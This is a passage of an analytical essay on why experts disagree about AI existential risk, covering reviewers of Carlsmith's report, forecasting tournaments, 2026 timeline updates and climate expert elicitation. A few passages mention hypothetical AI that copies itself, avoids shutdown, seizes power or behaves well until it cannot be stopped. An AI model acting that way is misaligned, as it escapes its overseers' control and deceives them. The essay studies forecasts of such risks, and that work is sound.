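Grant reviewers agree even less than these conference committees seem to. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from the reviewers and their circumstances. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The reliability of an average of *n* reviewers, each with reliability *r*, is:

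n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The funders used 3 to 5 reviewers per application on average, but would have needed 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly count as good.

This formula has the same form as the one for the effective number of reviewers, but here a high correlation is welcome because it suggests that reviewers are responding to the applications. It can't show that they are responding to the right things. If every reviewer is impressed by famous universities, their scores will correlate strongly and be wrong in the same way. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found very high agreement among reviewers of European grant proposals, which may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. Such agreement makes the decisions easier to repeat, but doesn't show that the money went to the best research.

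Nobody can calculate this kind of reliability for Carlsmith's reviewers, because they reviewed only one report. If they had also estimated the probability of each of twenty other catastrophes, those estimates would show whether Thorstad gives a tiny probability to nearly every catastrophe or finds AI takeover unusually unlikely.

### Reviewers who ought to disagree

A funder that recruits a computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher presumably hopes they will notice different things. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is legitimate, and that near-perfect agreement could mean the reviewers are too similar to catch one another's oversights.

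The researchers had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* also found that scores differed slightly more between pairs of reviewers with more expertise. Specialists may notice real strengths and flaws that others miss. They may also just use the scale differently, since an outside expert who scores a few applications has less chance to learn what other people mean by a "5".

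Hesselberg and colleagues point out that too much disagreement makes scores unreliable, even when the disagreement is well founded. A funder still has to decide whether to pay for the project. The case for diverse reviewers therefore supports valuing each specialist's comments, but gives little reason to trust any one specialist's overall score.

Carlsmith's report covers machine learning, business incentives, military power and ethics, and hardly anyone is an expert on them all. Yet nearly all the reviewers gave probabilities for nearly every premise, and the table of results gives their answers equal prominence. On timelines, for example, Anonymous 1's work on an AI research team is a reason to give that reviewer more weight than Wallace, a philosopher of physics. But people who build a technology can be too optimistic about its progress. Reviewers could help by marking the premises they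 know most about, much as one of Halstead's climate scientists vouched for only certain parts of the book.

Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification of noise that Kahneman developed with two co-authors. *Level noise* is one judge being harsher than others about everything. *Pattern noise* is a judge being unusually harsh about particular kinds of case. *Occasion noise* is the same judge giving a different answer on a different day. About half of the variance among the eight reviewers comes from general optimism or pessimism, which looks like level noise. Anonymous 1's very low probability for high-impact failures looks like pattern noise. But both labels fit only if the differences don't reflect knowledge. If Anonymous 1 was right that engineers would fix problems in time, that estimate was the most informative on the panel.

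### How the choice of reviewers shapes the spread

If a funder chooses reviewers because they disagree, their estimates will be more spread out than those in the field as a whole. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts think a risk is 5%, five think it is 50%, and five think it is 0.05%. If the funder chooses one expert with each opinion, the panel's highest estimate will be 1,000 times its lowest. Three experts chosen at random would all say 5% about 73% of the time. The first panel would be better for finding objections, but a reader who mistook it for a random sample would think the field was far more divided than it is.

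Open Philanthropy's search for reviewers who differed from Carlsmith probably widened the spread. Sending a note around a global priorities research institute to find reviewers may have narrowed it, since people who respond to such a note are likely to share some interests and assumptions.

The superforecasters had qualified through their accuracy on other questions, not through their opinions about AI, yet their direct estimates were at least as far apart as those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Open Philanthropy's search for dissenting views therefore can't be the main reason people's answers to this question differ so much. The choice of group may affect the median more than the spread. The median of the twelve reviewers' overall estimates is about 2.8%, while the superforecasters' was 0.3% in the first round and 1% at the end.

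Reviewers also choose whether readers see their answers. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the economist whose review stayed private was a specialist in AI, expertise that is scarce on the published list. One extra estimate, however extreme, could not have moved the median far, because it would have stayed between 2% and 3.5%. The total range is much more sensitive to a single new answer, which can widen it by any amount but can never narrow it. That is a good reason not to make too much of the four-million-fold difference between the highest and lowest estimates.

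A large survey of AI researchers would be a better guide to opinion in the field than either group, provided that the people who answered were similar to those who didn't. It would be much weaker evidence of whether that opinion is right. Respondents would probably spend minutes on the question instead of days, and few of them would have read a long report about it first. Having many respondents would also do little to reduce the errors they share. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 2,000 answers would be about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

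### Telling information from noise

The most direct way to measure occasion noise is to ask the same people the same question twice. If a reviewer says 2% in January and 6% in June, and has learned nothing in between, the threefold difference is noise. If most reviewers shifted by about that much while differing from one another by a factor of 100, occasion noise would explain only a small part of the spread.

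Two of Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the overall risk in two ways, though none repeated the exercise. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 1.5 times the product of his six probabilities. Garfinkel had expected a figure about five times the product he got, a gap nearly as large as the typical one between one of the eight reviewers and their average. If other reviewers' answers were as unstable as Garfinkel's, noise within each person could explain much of the spread among the eight. It could not explain Thorstad's result, which is thousands of times lower than any of theirs.

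Asking someone the same question again won't reveal every error, because they may misunderstand it in the same way each time. A funder could guard against reading too much into one group's estimates by sending the report to two separate panels, as in the NeurIPS experiment. With people as divided as the eight reviewers, the averages of two randomly chosen panels of four would typically differ by a factor of about three by chance alone.

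Reviewers' stated reasons can sometimes show whether a difference between their estimates is noise. A reviewer may have misread a premise, as Anonymous 2 may have done, and correcting such mistakes removes part of the spread without anyone learning anything about AI. Garfinkel's fire-exit example is different because it gives other people a specific case to examine.

But people can give reasons for noisy judgements too. The NeurIPS committees that unanimously reached opposite decisions wrote reviews to support them. It is also easier to tell from a reason which way an estimate should move than how far, as with Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence.

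Track records provide evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive someone is. In the analysis by Satopää and colleagues, superforecasters had a noise score of 0.28, compared with 1.02 for untrained people who worked alone. Their information score was 0.60, compared with 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect knowledge. Part of this advantage comes from how the tournament selected them, since very noisy forecasters could hardly have finished in the top 2%. But the researchers also randomly assigned some ordinary forecasters to training, and among people working alone it reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70.

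The superforecasters' disagreement about AI is striking given those scores. Their skill at limiting noise may not carry over to questions about such distant events. Or their answers may contain little noise and reflect firmly held but very different starting opinions. Asking them the same question again after a few months would help decide between these explanations.

Even an excellent track record is weak evidence of who is right when the probabilities are very small. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.5% gets 0.000025. That difference is tiny compared with the superforecasters' average score of 0.08. Satopää and colleagues also had to replace every forecast of 0% with 0.01% for their calculations, and 0.01% is 500 times Thorstad's estimate for AI catastrophe. Testing Garfinkel's 0.4% against Thorstad's 0.00002% would require records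 of hundreds of comparable dangers. If 250 of them passed without a catastrophe, the result would favour Thorstad's figure by less than three to one.

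## Do discussion and later events bring the estimates together?

Discussion has hardly brought the estimates together. In two projects, people with very different estimates of AI risk exchanged arguments for weeks or months and finished almost as far apart as they started. Later events have had more effect, because AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. But even if all of Carlsmith's reviewers became certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070, most of the spread in their estimates would remain.

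### Why talking should help

If two people disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, talking should narrow the gap, as it would for the two forecasters in the coin game who each knew the result of a different flip. Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this idea. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people can't disagree about a probability if they started with the same opinions (their *priors*) and their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The assumption of identical priors is the weak point, because two people who start with different ideas about how often new technology leads to disaster could share every fact they have and still disagree.

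### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions.

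Participants worked in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant years it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. This gives people a reason to learn how others think, but it gives no extra reward to someone who is right when everyone else is wrong.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the final median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

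| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

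Karger and colleagues would find the lack of movement puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions about a future too distant for them to be proved wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is weak support, because someone who sincerely expects an AI takeover in 2060 would make the same pattern of forecasts.

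Some participants doubted that the tournament had tested persuasion. One, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, commented on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion, and that it was poor. A biology expert had failed to convince superforecasters of the dangers of synthetic biology, partly because rules against spreading hazardous information limited what participants could say. Another participant thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

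These are a few people's recollections, and other teams may have argued more. But information can't narrow the gap between estimates if nobody shares it, so the tournament is only weak evidence that discussion doesn't narrow it.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute's next project dealt with much of this objection. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI to work on the subject for eight weeks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a joint project by people on opposite sides of a dispute.

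The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had recommended. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
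| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned figure divided by sceptical figure | 250 | 167 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. The discussion may have had even less effect than this, since many participants told the Forecasting Research Institute that their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left this claim out when they described that position. Soares had made much the same point against Carlsmith's list of premises, and someone used to asking how a catastrophe would happen may easily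 overlook it.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the quality of the discussion in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours of discussion, but nobody has tried a discussion that long.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's theory held. The AI groups had no experiment that could show this, so they looked for later events that might settle their disagreement.

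### Why no single question would settle it

The participants searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For the median pair, with one person from each group, one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this a chance of around 1%. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The rest follows from the rule that a person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

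0.1% ≈ (1% × 1%) + (99% × 0.09%)

A sceptic therefore saw a 99% chance that their estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%, and a 1% chance that it would rise to 1%. Even the higher figure would be a twentieth of the concerned group's 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much probably can't find one question that they expect to bring their estimates together. If they could, they would already disagree less. But this limit applies only to what participants expected. Events that the sceptics gave a 1% chance could still happen, and several of these could change the sceptics' estimates a lot.

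Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Treating a well-informed colleague's change of mind as evidence can be sensible, but it also means that a group may keep a shared mistake because each member is waiting for the others to change their minds first.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates for the distant future were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have one of several terrible effects on humanity within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

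This comparison extends the deadline by centuries and also adds outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The medians don't show how much each change contributed. The tournament's figures suggest that the deadline matters a good deal, since the ratio of experts' to superforecasters' estimates fell from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100 while the definition of extinction stayed the same.

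Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Part of the reason seems to be that the two groups started with different priors, whereas Aumann's theorem assumes shared ones. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested that their position might explain this, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

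### Scoring the tournament's early forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
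| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The same rapid advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to a single surprise. Averaging the probabilities favours the experts by 2.5 to one. Multiplying them would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but that assumes the results were independent.

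Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Both groups were too optimistic about these technologies, but the superforecasters were closer. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected technology generally to move quickly.

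The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores so far are little help in deciding whose estimates for 2100 to trust. However, the scores may be a poor measure of skill at foreseeing upheaval. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and a rule that always predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster.

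*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the same people's answers in the first and eighth rounds of a repeated survey about how important AI will be. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which 43% of them thought most likely in the eighth round. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Both groups raised their estimates, superforecasters by more, so events seem to have brought them somewhat closer.

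### The timelines premise in late 2026

Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities from 10% to apparently over 99% that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Although 2070 is more than 40 years away, the lowest estimates already look badly wrong.

AI agents now plan and carry out long projects, and any leading chatbot can explain what an AI system could do with more money or computing power. The remaining requirement is to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, and AI arguably already does so in research whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics.

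Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, have published new forecasts as members of the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the world's best human researchers instead. Such a system would almost certainly meet Carlsmith's definition.

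Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%.

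They had also been surprised by how slow progress was. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario their group had published. In July they raised this to about 75%. The METR estimate implies that AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of that scenario. Such large swings are a reason for caution about the exact year, but an error of several years would make no difference to a premise with a 2070 deadline.

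Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful about AI's research abilities. They see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. It gives much less support to Wallace's 10% for 2070. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly.

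The next table shows what would happen if the reviewers treated the timelines premise as certain and left their other probabilities unchanged. The first three rows use the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered all six premises.

| | Original answers | Timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the products | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Highest product divided by lowest | about 110 | 42 |
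| Typical distance from the geometric mean | factor of 5.7 | factor of 4.1 |
| Highest divided by lowest, including Thorstad | 2.0 million | 1.9 million |

If the timelines premise were settled as true, the typical estimate would nearly double and the eight reviewers would disagree somewhat less. The gap between Thorstad and Kokotajlo would barely change, because they had given that premise similar probabilities, 75% and 77%.

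The reviewers who were most confident about timelines also disagreed about the overall risk. Anonymous 1 and Soares both thought APS systems very likely, but their overall estimates were 2% and over 77%. Being right about the technology is therefore little evidence of being right about the danger, much as in the tournament.

In practice, reviewers would probably change their later answers too. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, there are four decades for a takeover to happen before Carlsmith's deadline. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's worries about an early arrival would raise their estimate further. But someone who had expected the first such systems to cause disaster quickly should become less worried with each year that they don't.

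### What people disagree about now

The two groups that published on 10 November 2026 agree that AI is advancing quickly and could transform society, but they disagree about what it will take to keep people safe.

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They fear that a company will use a misaligned one to build still more capable systems, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In Carlsmith's terms, they worry about alignment difficulty and expect a failure there to be very hard to recover from.

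Kapoor and colleagues think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat alignment as one of many defences and want society's resilience to become central. Their argument bears mostly on high-impact failures and disempowerment, the premises on which the superforecasters had been much more optimistic than Carlsmith.

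The medicine example is more reassuring about the pace of ordinary change than about takeover. Regulators can delay a new drug because its maker needs their approval, but a system trying to seize power would not ask for approval. Institutions could still help by securing computers against attack or limiting what AI systems control, but those defences need to be in place before such a system exists.

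So the dispute has moved only partly towards the later premises. People still disagree about capabilities, but they now ask whether AI will automate research within a year or two, whereas Carlsmith asked about the next half-century. Much of the disagreement was about the later premises from the start. Asking the original twelve reviewers to complete the same form again would be a cleaner test, because Kapoor and colleagues were not among them and did not estimate probabilities for Carlsmith's premises.

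Some of the newest forecasts will be easier to check than Carlsmith's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. A trillion-dollar failure in that time would force most of the optimists to revise their estimates sharply. A year without one would be harder to interpret, because Garfinkel could take it as a sign that training works, while Carlsmith worried about systems that behave well until nobody can stop them.

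## What has expert disagreement shown in climate assessment?

Climate researchers have collected expert estimates for more than thirty years, long enough to see how some early disagreements turned out. Estimates of the economic damage from warming depended heavily on whether the expert was an economist or a natural scientist. Estimates of warming were much closer together, and the accepted range has since narrowed. The headline sea level figures in a 2007 assessment misled some readers because they left out a process that scientists understood poorly and disagreed about.

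### Economists and natural scientists

In the early 1990s there was little evidence about what global warming would cost, so the economist William Nordhaus interviewed nineteen social and natural scientists in depth and asked them for subjective probabilities for the losses under several scenarios. Their answers, reported in *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), varied enormously, and much of the disagreement was between disciplines. The natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as the mainstream economists did.

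One respondent joked that economists know little about ecosystems, while scientists know equally little about how well economies adapt. If so, each group had information the other lacked, and the average estimate from either group alone would have been unreliable. The two groups may also have had different events in mind. In their damage estimates, economists have typically assumed that no *tipping point*, such as the collapse of a large ice sheet, will occur before 2100, whereas someone who expects such a collapse would include the damage from it.

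Discipline is a much poorer predictor of the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers. Wallace and Thorstad are both philosophers, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000.

Later surveys covered far more economists. Howard and Sylvan (2016) contacted everyone who had published a climate article in a highly ranked economics journal since 1994. The economist Robert Pindyck had suggested abandoning the usual computer models and instead averaging experts' estimates of the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Howard and Sylvan preferred to ask experts about uncertain inputs, such as the damage from a given amount of warming, and put the answers into the models. Open Philanthropy similarly used its form to ask reviewers about each premise. This approach lets readers see which input produced an unusual result.

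In a larger survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), 738 of the 2,169 economists invited took part. According to PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, they were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier. This brings economists closer to the natural scientists' view, but it doesn't show that the gap Nordhaus found has closed, because the survey included only economists who publish on climate and only 34% of those invited responded.

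The spread of expert estimates can matter for policy even if the typical estimate stays the same. In *Climate Change Policy*, Tim Roughgarden and Stephen Schneider set out methods for including outlying damage estimates when calculating how far to cut emissions. Earlier studies that allowed for this kind of uncertainty had usually found larger cuts worthwhile. Suppose nine experts expect warming to cost 1% of world income and a tenth expects 30%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 3.9%. A government that gives all ten equal weight should prepare for much more damage than the typical expert predicts.

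### Climate sensitivity since 1979

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Experts have estimated it repeatedly, so it is a good test of whether early disagreement was informative. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a "likely" range, which has at least about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

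| Year | Assessment | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney Report | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C |
| 2020 | Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors | 2.6–3.9°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C |

The Charney range came from just two early climate models, as *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) points out. The current range is half as wide and draws on climate models, the historical record and evidence from the distant past.

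In 1995 the engineer Granger Morgan and the physicist David Keith published interviews with 16 American climate scientists. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft guide from the US government's Climate Change Science Program, summarises the results. All but one of the scientists largely agreed about climate sensitivity, but they disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator.

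The guide describes sensitivity as a quantity that scientists had widely discussed, so they may have agreed on it because they knew what answer their colleagues considered sensible. If they had agreed because of their knowledge of the physics, one might have expected them to agree more on the temperature difference too.

Fifteen years later, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010). Ten of them gave climate sensitivity a more than 17% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The researchers read the IPCC's 2007 range as allowing at most 17%. The other four scientists gave 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%, according to *'Tipping Points'* (Knappenberger, 2010), a critical post on a free-market energy blog.

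The scientists also predicted how much the world would warm between 2000 and 2050 if greenhouse gases increased moderately. Their median predictions ran from 0.8 to 1.8°C. Some of the ranges to which they gave a 50% chance didn't overlap, so at most one range in each such pair could contain the right answer. Yet all 14 named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty, so they agreed about what researchers most needed to study.

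Knappenberger objected to the choice of experts. He said about half had worked on studies that found very high sensitivity possible, and none on studies that suggested a very low value. He also thought they were ignoring evidence. The climate researcher James Annan had argued that the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C was below 5%, and complained that the new answers were more alarmist than those given 15 years earlier.

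The IPCC's later estimate falls between Annan's and those of most of the experts. Its 2021 report also gives a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. If the probability outside each range is split evenly above and below it, there is a 17% chance of more than 4°C and a 5% chance of more than 5°C. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C is therefore between 5% and 17%, which is lower than the estimates of ten of the 14 experts.

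The ten were not necessarily wrong, because a person can reasonably give an outcome a 25% chance and lower it when better evidence arrives. The comparison suggests that a good part of the early uncertainty was real and that research could reduce it. Most of Zickfeld's experts had expected only modest progress over the next 20 years, but the width of the IPCC's likely range fell by 40% from 2007 to 2021.

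Some researchers still reject the range. Lewis (2025), in *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research*, disputes the 2020 assessment, and his own published estimate is about 2.2°C. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially above 3°C. Recent evidence counts more against low values than high ones. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) reports that models with low sensitivity don't match satellite measurements. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) gives a statistical estimate with a 66% range of about 2.2 to 3.8°C, close to the IPCC's.

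Even the dissenters' estimates are within a factor of about two of one another. The climate experts are all estimating a temperature that physics and past climates constrain, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers were estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. The closest climate equivalent is the probability of an extreme outcome, and the experts disagreed more about that, as their answers on 4.5°C show.

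### How interviewers draw out an estimate

Morgan's interviews are a form of *expert elicitation*, a formal procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. Morgan illustrates it in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* with a colleague estimating how long the drive to the airport takes. The interviewer first asks for the longest it could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When asked if it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls missing a flight when it took an hour. After another prompt, the colleague raises the maximum to 65 minutes. The interviewer then does the same for the minimum, and asks for a best guess only at the end.

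The order matters because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Interviewers also ask experts to explain how the truth could lie outside their range. CCSP reports that this question reduces overconfidence quite well, while general lessons about it have little effect.

Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an expert's answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows the result but distrusts it, perhaps because of how the other group calibrates its instruments. Both responses help explain the disagreement. Carlsmith's written comments served a similar purpose, but they came after the reviewers had settled on their numbers.

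Open Philanthropy's form differed from this procedure by asking for one probability per premise, with no range, and by letting reviewers see Carlsmith's figures first. Some of the elicitation would have been hard to copy, since a probability already expresses uncertainty and CCSP advises against asking for a range around one. It makes an exception when two people both say 30% but one knows far more about the subject. A range can then show how easily each would change their mind, which would have been useful for a panel of engineers and philosophers.

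An experiment Morgan describes strongly supports the form's requirement for numbers. Members of a scientific advisory committee to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote down the probabilities they took words like "likely" to mean. Their minimum probabilities for "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude. If Carlsmith's reviewers had answered in words, their answers could have hidden some of the most extreme disagreements and suggested others that didn't exist.

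In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues had climate scientists choose between bets on climate sensitivity. A noticeable share made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain, even for such a well-studied quantity. This suggests that some experts who write "15%" on a form may not have a belief that precise.

Morgan also warns that people who know a great deal about a subject can't always predict it. He doubts their predictions most when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. By that standard, experts should be more reliable on climate sensitivity than on economic damage, and least reliable on premises such as whether governments would contain a misaligned AI system.

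### Ice sheets and the 2007 sea-level range

When experts write a summary together, they can make their field look more certain than it is. In 2007, the IPCC estimated how strongly aerosols, tiny particles in the air, affect the planet's energy balance. CCSP compares that estimate with separate interviews of 24 specialists. Thirteen gave a 90% range that extended clearly below the IPCC's, and seven gave a range that extended above it.

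Sea level was a more serious case. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The figures left out the full effect of faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because models could not yet represent it and the published research gave no agreed basis for an estimate. The IPCC explained this and said it was not giving an upper bound. But 59 cm was the highest number in the table, and a city planning a sea wall could easily treat it as the worst case.

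Keith and the glaciologist Shawn Marshall were then interviewing ice specialists. CCSP reports that their first eight responses showed even greater signs of overconfidence in the IPCC's sea-level figures than the aerosol interviews had. By leaving out a disputed process, the IPCC had in effect set its contribution close to zero, and hardly any specialist believed it was that small.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tried to fill the gap in 2013 with a structured elicitation of ice-sheet specialists. The specialists' combined median estimate was a 29 cm rise in sea level by 2100 from the ice sheets alone, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. They were undecided whether recent ice loss was a lasting trend or natural variation.

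Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 specialists in 2019. For 2°C of warming, the median contribution was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, those figures rose to 51 and 178 cm. The specialists had become less certain since the IPCC's 2013 report, as they learned more about how ice sheets might become unstable. Research narrowed the range for climate sensitivity but widened it for ice, so a few more years of study may not bring reviewers into agreement.

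In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise, but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. Readers could therefore see the range that most of the evidence supported as well as the higher outcome that some specialists feared.

In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan recommends questioning IPCC authors individually before they start work on a joint text. The group can still reach a consensus, but anyone can then compare that consensus with what each member believed beforehand.

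The IPCC also declines to give probabilities for its emissions scenarios, which depend on politics. Schneider argued in 2001 that this leaves policy analysts to guess the probabilities themselves. Wynes, Davis and colleagues later asked 211 IPCC authors for their own views (*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, 2024). Most doubted that countries would meet the Paris Agreement's temperature targets. Authors with extreme opinions also tended to overestimate how close their colleagues' opinions were to their own, as did the most worried participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Publishing individual estimates can correct that mistake.

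### Weighting experts by performance

Bamber and Aspinall gave some specialists' answers more weight than others, using the mathematician Roger Cooke's method of *performance weighting*. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For ice specialists, these might concern past measurements. Each expert gives three numbers per question: a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

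Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The organisers measure how far each expert departs from this pattern:

departure = 2 × N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

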